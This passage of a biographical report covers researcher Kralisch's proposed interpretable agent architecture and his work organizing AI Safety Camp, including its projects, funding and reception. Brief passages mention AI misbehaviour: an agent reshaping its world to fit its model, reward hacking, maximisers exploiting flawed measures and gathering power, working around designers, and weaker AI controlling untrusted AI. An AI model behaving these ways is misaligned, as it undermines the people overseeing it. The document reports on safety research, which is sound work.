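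A person could in principle stop the system at any step and see its current objective, the things it is considering and how it models their effects on each other. The designers could also limit how large a scene the agent can consider, instead of letting it learn the most useful size.

Kralisch says a Stage is readable only if people know what its points and links refer to. A new concept gets its meaning entirely from its connections to old ones, so a long chain of concepts the agent made could be hard to follow. Kralisch expects readability to depend on how "clean" the agent's learning has been, and thinks designing the training environment might be the hardest part of the research. The Stage's prediction also may not be the only influence on the agent's action, in which case reading the Stage won't fully explain that action.

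Kralisch doubts that people can strictly control a superintelligence, so the larger plan is to align a simple agent in a very simple world and then make the world more complicated in small steps. Each step might change the world's rules or add finer detail, a new kind of object, or more of what is already there. Kralisch asks readers to suggest any kinds of change missing from this list. These are all changes to the environment, but the agent would also become more capable and would have to stay aligned as it did.

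Readers mostly discussed constraint satisfaction. One argued that it is a large part of human reasoning, and that AI systems which add search to neural networks only use brute force. Another replied that a language model can do something similar when a user includes the constraints in the question. This challenges the PSCA, because developers have less reason to build a new architecture if existing models can already do this. Language models have since become much better at unfamiliar problems, which strengthens the challenge on capability but not on readability. In his reply, Kralisch discussed a different problem, how to design an architecture that is under no pressure to work around its designers' decisions as it develops.

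Kralisch wrote, "I don't strongly expect this to work", but could not yet see where it had to fail. Work had started on a prototype for two-dimensional games or a simplified Minecraft, though Kralisch called this "not my most efficient activity". No test results seem to be public. Readers can check an essay for contradictions in how the parts are supposed to fit together, but it would take a working system to show whether it learns useful concepts and whether people can still read the Stage after it has.

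### The conversation with Claude

Three months later, on 24 July 2024, Kralisch posted *Research Discussion on PSCA with Claude Sonnet 3.5*, an edited conversation with Anthropic's language model. Much of the design was still missing. Kralisch had not specified how the Prop-room would learn, and was not confident of knowing enough to consider all the right candidates. Some colleagues were interested in collaborating, but Kralisch thought they would need funding and a concrete plan.

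Kralisch proposed a new part, the Scene Generator, to choose which concepts to put on the Stage and in how much detail. To learn the right amount of detail, the prototype could run two Stages at once, one using its best guess and the other trying alternatives. Each point and link might carry a measure of uncertainty, and the system would keep frequently visited scenes in memory for longer.

The most interesting idea is that an agent can make its model of the world more useful either by correcting the model or by changing the world to fit it. If the training world is too simple, changing it may be easier, and the agent could develop a strong habit of reshaping its surroundings before it understands them. This is the Stone's captured territory seen from the agent's side, and it makes the plan to start in a very simple world look less obviously safe.

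Claude first suggested a list of standard methods for learning. When Kralisch asked it to choose one approach and defend it, it proposed combining hierarchical graphs, algorithms for discovering causes, and measures of uncertainty. This is a reasonable outline for a project, but Claude didn't test any of it. It also confused the Prop-room with long-term memory, and Kralisch explained that the Prop-room would hold the idea of an orchard, while long-term memory would hold a particular orchard and its trees.

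Claude was consistently positive about the design, which is weak evidence in its favour. Kralisch openly steered the conversation and said the aim was partly to get more ideas into writing. The unpublished part of the conversation included pseudocode (an informal outline of a program) and troubleshooting for the prototype. The post has a vote score of minus two and no comments.

### Research since July 2024

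That conversation was the last research post on Kralisch's LessWrong profile as of May 2026. There seems to be no public record of a later paper or camp project that Kralisch led or co-wrote, although Kralisch may have continued the research privately or advised teams without being named.

The closest later work is Petillo's project at the tenth camp, from January to April 2025. The team compared three ways of seeing language models, as tools, agents and simulators, and asked what each would mean for alignment. In *Simulators vs Agents*, Petillo (2025) introduces the resulting series of posts with the idea, close to Kralisch's, that a model can reproduce the goals and reasoning of human-like agents without having goals itself. Kralisch is not among the five team members named by AI Safety Camp (2025), or in the author credits for the last post in the series, *Lenses, Metaphors, and Meaning*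 (Petillo, Herrington and colleagues, 2025).

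## Organizing AI Safety Camp since 2024

Kralisch joined the organizing team between the end of April and late August 2024. On 29 April, the day Kralisch published the five essays, Linda Linsefors wrote for AI Safety Camp that the ninth edition had just ended. It had 159 participants, the most so far, and only two staff, Linsefors and Ellen, the fewest so far. By 23 August there were three organizers. In *Invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp (Virtual Edition, 2025)*, Linsefors, Ellen and Kralisch (2024) asked researchers to propose projects for the tenth edition. This seems to be the earliest document that presents Kralisch as an organizer.

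A secondary website gives 2023 as the starting year, which is wrong if Linsefors counted the staff correctly. Whoever wrote it may have been thinking of the 2023 camp, where Kralisch led a project but didn't help run the programme.

In a fundraising update after the ninth edition, Ellen wrote that there was money for a "trial organiser" to help evaluate and refine a growing number of project proposals. Ellen didn't name anyone, but the description fits what Kralisch went on to do.

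### The organizer's year

The camp's calendar hardly changes from year to year. Organizers plan in August, invite proposals in September and help applicants improve them in October. Teams form in November and December and work from mid-January to mid-April.

October is probably the hardest month for someone in Kralisch's job, because the organizers comment individually on every proposal, which Linsefors called "the biggest bottleneck in our system". For the tenth edition, AI Safety Camp paired each applicant with the organizer whose ideas were closest to their own, and guaranteed at least one call to everyone who applied on time. Former leads and a few other trusted people also gave feedback.

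The organizers then had to decide whether the project would make the world safer if it succeeded, whether a remote team could do it in three months, and whether the lead had enough skill and time. They also looked for ways it could do harm. The most common danger is that a safety project speeds up AI capabilities, and the camp rejects any project it expects to help capabilities more than safety.

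That rule can be hard to apply. For its tenth edition, AI Safety Camp announced a project led by Anton Zheltoukhov, from Kralisch's 2023 team. Zheltoukhov suspected that language models could do much more with better prompts and scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. If so, safety tests underestimate the risk. But a team can only find out by getting the models to do more, and the methods that work for the testers will work for other people too. Before the work starts, an organizer has to guess whether the benefit to safety testing will outweigh the effect of making models more capable.

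On the fundraising page for the eleventh edition, Linsefors explained that AI Safety Camp accepts every project that meets a minimum standard. She expected people to disagree strongly about which ones were useless. Chris Leong, who led a project in the tenth edition and thanked Kralisch among others, wanted a stricter filter. He argued that newcomers would learn to think about impact if the camp insisted on a strong case for each project. Linsefors replied that the camp already required a case that made sense, but this only partly answers Leong, because a case can make sense without being strong.

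Linsefors wrote in January 2025 that organizers had very little involvement in the research once they had accepted a project. In comments on AI Safety Camp's December 2024 funding appeal, an organizer wrote that general communications and logistics took up more than half of the organizers' time. Kralisch therefore probably influences the research most in October, when he comments on plans and decides which leads will get a team.

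Kralisch coordinates technical and conceptual research. Each organizer could accept projects independently, so his judgement matters a good deal in that area. He also mentors junior researchers privately, which leaves almost no public record.

### The tenth edition

The tenth camp ran from January to April 2025. The organizers received 405 applications, up 65% from the year before, for 32 projects, up 19%. Applications per project rose from about nine to about 13. Ellen counted roughly five projects on stopping or pausing AI, which left about 27 for Kralisch and Linsefors to share.

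AI Safety Camp published varied results in September 2025. One team invented toy worlds with random scientific laws and tested whether language models could discover the laws by experiment. The leading models of the time could, but not reliably. Another team found that GPT-2, a small, old language model, depends heavily on punctuation marks in several of its layers. A DeepSeek model does so in only one layer, and Google's Gemma doesn't in any. Researchers who work out how one model reasons therefore can't assume that another reasons the same way.

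A project can change substantially between an organizer's approval of the plan in October and the finished study in April. Sohaib Imran, also from the 2023 team, had planned to study whether models do more reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how their developers score them, after reading descriptions of those flaws. His team instead found that larger models revise their beliefs more consistently with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence.

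Some teams were open about what had not worked. One studied the errors of sparse autoencoders, tools meant to split a network's activity into features people can read. It got stuck training a further tool, and some of its other experiments were inconclusive. A team of 23 studied how networks learn differential equations because it thought exact mathematics would be easier to interpret than language. It had only preliminary results by the end.

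Johannes Mayer's project was the closest to Kralisch's own architecture. Mayer wanted to design the algorithms of intelligence directly instead of letting training produce them, so that people could reason about the finished system. The team of three reported conceptual and theoretical progress on modelling simple environments. Like Kralisch's essays, this progress is difficult for an outsider to check.

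The teams did all of this work. Judging Kralisch's part in it would require comparing the first drafts with the revised proposals to see what his comments changed, but the camp publishes only the accepted versions.

### The eleventh edition

Linsefors stopped organizing before the eleventh edition. She wrote that she was tired of it and wanted to do other things, that this was normal for her after running the same event a few times, and that nothing was wrong with the camp.

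That left Kralisch with all the research proposals. In an appeal on the donation site Every.org, AI Safety Camp reported that he had evaluated 31 and accepted 19. He had three weeks between the first drafts and the revised ones, so he had to review about ten proposals a week, each with written comments and a call. AI Safety Camp had limited applicants to two proposals each, possibly because the organizers expected this workload. A year earlier, applicants could submit as many as they liked.

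The number of projects to stop or pause AI doubled to ten. With Kralisch's 19, the total was 29, two more than AI Safety Camp announced in November, perhaps because some leads withdrew. The organizers had hoped for 40. Research projects fell from about 27 to 19 at most. The obvious explanation is the lack of a third organizer, but Kralisch might also have judged more strictly or received fewer good proposals. There seems to be no public figure for rejections in the tenth edition for comparison.

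One project is close to Kralisch's goal of designing a powerful agent that doesn't become a "Superoptimiser". Jobst Heitzig proposed agents that do not maximise any measure of what people want. Heitzig argued that a capable maximiser will exploit any error in such a measure and gather power for itself. Heitzig's agents would instead try to increase humans' long-term power, but only "softly", without pushing the measure of that power to its extreme. Such an agent would need a good model of the world and of how people behave, but would not have to know what they want.

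This avoids the hard problem of writing down human values, but somebody still has to define human power, and an agent could exploit an error in that definition too. The soft optimisation is meant to limit the damage, so a lot depends on whether it stays soft in a very capable system.

At least six people from teams in the tenth edition led or co-led projects in the eleventh. Sean Herrington, who had worked on Petillo's simulator project, led one on the assumptions behind predictions of human extinction. Ihor Kendiukhov moved from Imran's team to a project on using weaker, trusted AI systems to help control untrusted ones. This is some of the better evidence about the camp in Kralisch's time because it shows newcomers taking on more responsibility within a year, though it doesn't show that they found work outside the camp.

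The edition was due to end with MAISU 2026, the Minimal AI Safety Unconference, planned as an online event from 24 to 27 April. Kralisch helped announce it on 15 April. At an unconference, participants propose most of the sessions themselves. No attendance figures seem to be public.

### Paying for the camp

Ellen reported spending $189,000 on the tenth edition, or about $5,900 per project. Salaries for three organizers took $110,000 and stipends $76,000, leaving about $3,000 for everything else. The camp is cheap to run, but it can't save much without paying people less.

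In December 2024 the organizers asked for donations for the eleventh edition. With $15,000 they would support ten projects but not run a full camp. A full edition would take $40,000, a third organizer $70,000, and stipends for participants $300,000. With $40,000 in donations and about $21,000 left over from earlier camps, Kralisch and Ellen would each receive $30,500.

Donors on Manifund gave $45,115, more than two thirds of it in two gifts. That was enough for a full edition with two organizers, which the camp then ran. When the camp called for project leads in September 2025, it had no money for stipends.

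One commenter on the appeal passed on someone else's complaint that the camp's scope was too broad. The commenter liked the range of projects but guessed that it made fundraising harder, and asked whether donors could fund technical research and advocacy separately. An organizer answered that this would add administrative work and could cause conflict within the camp. By late 2025 the organizers had changed their minds and let donors who gave at least $5,000 choose an area. Two donors gave a total of $15,000 for projects to stop or pause AI, and a third gave $5,000 without conditions. Nobody had yet reserved money for Kralisch's side of the programme.

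### Outside opinion

Most of the comments on the Manifund page are from alumni, and nearly all are warm, but people who disliked the camp had little reason to write there. Leong's comment is among the most useful because it describes leading a project while Kralisch was an organizer. Leong wrote that the weekly meetings kept the work moving and that the team suggested ideas Leong would never have considered. Erik Leklem, who took part in the eleventh edition, wrote on the page for the twelfth that the camp had been a big part of the decision to leave a US government career for AI safety. However, Leklem's project was on building a mass movement, which is closer to Ellen's area than to Kralisch's.

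The organizers open their appeals by quoting the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who was passing on what other people said when he called the camp "the gold standard for this type of thing". Austin Chen, who gave $1,000, also relied on what others had written. Chen was hesitant about the projects to stop or pause AI and unsure what to make of Linsefors's departure.

A discussion on LessWrong in January 2025 was much more critical. One commenter had heard from many people near the camp that it had got worse, and thought closing it would be slightly better than keeping it open. The commenter objected mainly to Ellen, and found Ellen's arguments that AGI cannot be controlled incomprehensible. Ellen asked for specifics and objected to people judging a person before discussing the arguments.

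Linsefors answered that she would have accepted every project Ellen accepted, so she found it hard to see how Ellen's views could have lowered the quality. The commenter also believed that Ellen put people off applying, and reported hearing this come up in three or four conversations. The 65% rise in applications suggests that the effect was not large, although it can't show who decided not to apply.

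Lucius Bushnaq, who took part in the sixth camp and has given $5,500, had not heard that the camp was getting worse and thought the recent editions looked good. He was somewhat worried about losing Linsefors but thought Kralisch had a good chance of filling the gap, because Kralisch had good technical knowledge and had reportedly settled in well as an organizer. Linsefors also vouched for Kralisch as her replacement but warned that running the camp at its current size required three people.

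Both sides relied partly on what they had heard. Kralisch had been an organizer for less than a year, and the first edition he helped organize had only just begun, so the favourable comments were predictions more than assessments. The criticism mostly concerned editions before he joined.

### The alumni figures

In their appeal for the eleventh edition, the organizers reported camp totals of 10 organizations founded and 43 jobs. They published the appeal before any team in the tenth edition had finished, so the totals don't measure Kralisch's work. The organizers also listed $1.4 million in later grants to projects that began in the first nine editions. Kralisch's 2023 project is not on that list.

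A few projects account for most of the grant money. A project from the eighth camp on policy for high-risk AI received $594,000. Another $305,000 went to research on whether AGI can be made safe at all, which appears to be the project that Ellen leads with the researcher Anders Sandberg. The organizers consider jobs at OpenAI harmful on balance, and Ellen cited the alumni who went to OpenAI and DeepMind as a reason not to donate.

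### The twelfth edition

In late January 2026, with 41 days left in its appeal for the twelfth edition, AI Safety Camp had raised nothing on Manifund towards a minimum of $20,000 and a goal of $90,000. One donor then gave $40,000, and four small gifts brought the total to $40,290. Ellen's Manifund account shows no later donations to the edition as of November 2026.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on existential risk, had promised to match donations. The matching money still available fell from $110,000 to $90,000 and then to $50,000, which fits the $20,000 raised on Every.org and the $40,000 gift. If the fund paid its share, the camp had about $80,000 from the Manifund appeal. This was well short of the $126,000 the organizers wanted for basic costs, and even further below the amount at which they would try to hire someone else.

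In the March version of the appeal, AI Safety Camp also planned to examine the assumptions behind research proposals more rigorously during the application process. This partly addresses Leong's criticism. It would also give Kralisch more work in October, unless the camp finds the extra organizer or accepts fewer proposals.

It is unclear whether the twelfth edition is going ahead. Donations passed the fundraiser's minimum, but the camp published its last two calls for project leads in August and September, and a similar call for the twelfth is hard to find. On the usual calendar, leads would be choosing their teams in December 2026. The organizers may have announced the edition only on the camp's own website, changed the dates, or decided on something smaller, as they had been prepared to do in 2025.

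Kralisch still seems to be one of the two people in charge. In November 2026, Ellen's Manifund profile described the two as coordinating the programme together, and Kralisch uses the title "research coordinator" on the EA Forum. Neither description is dated, so either could be outdated.
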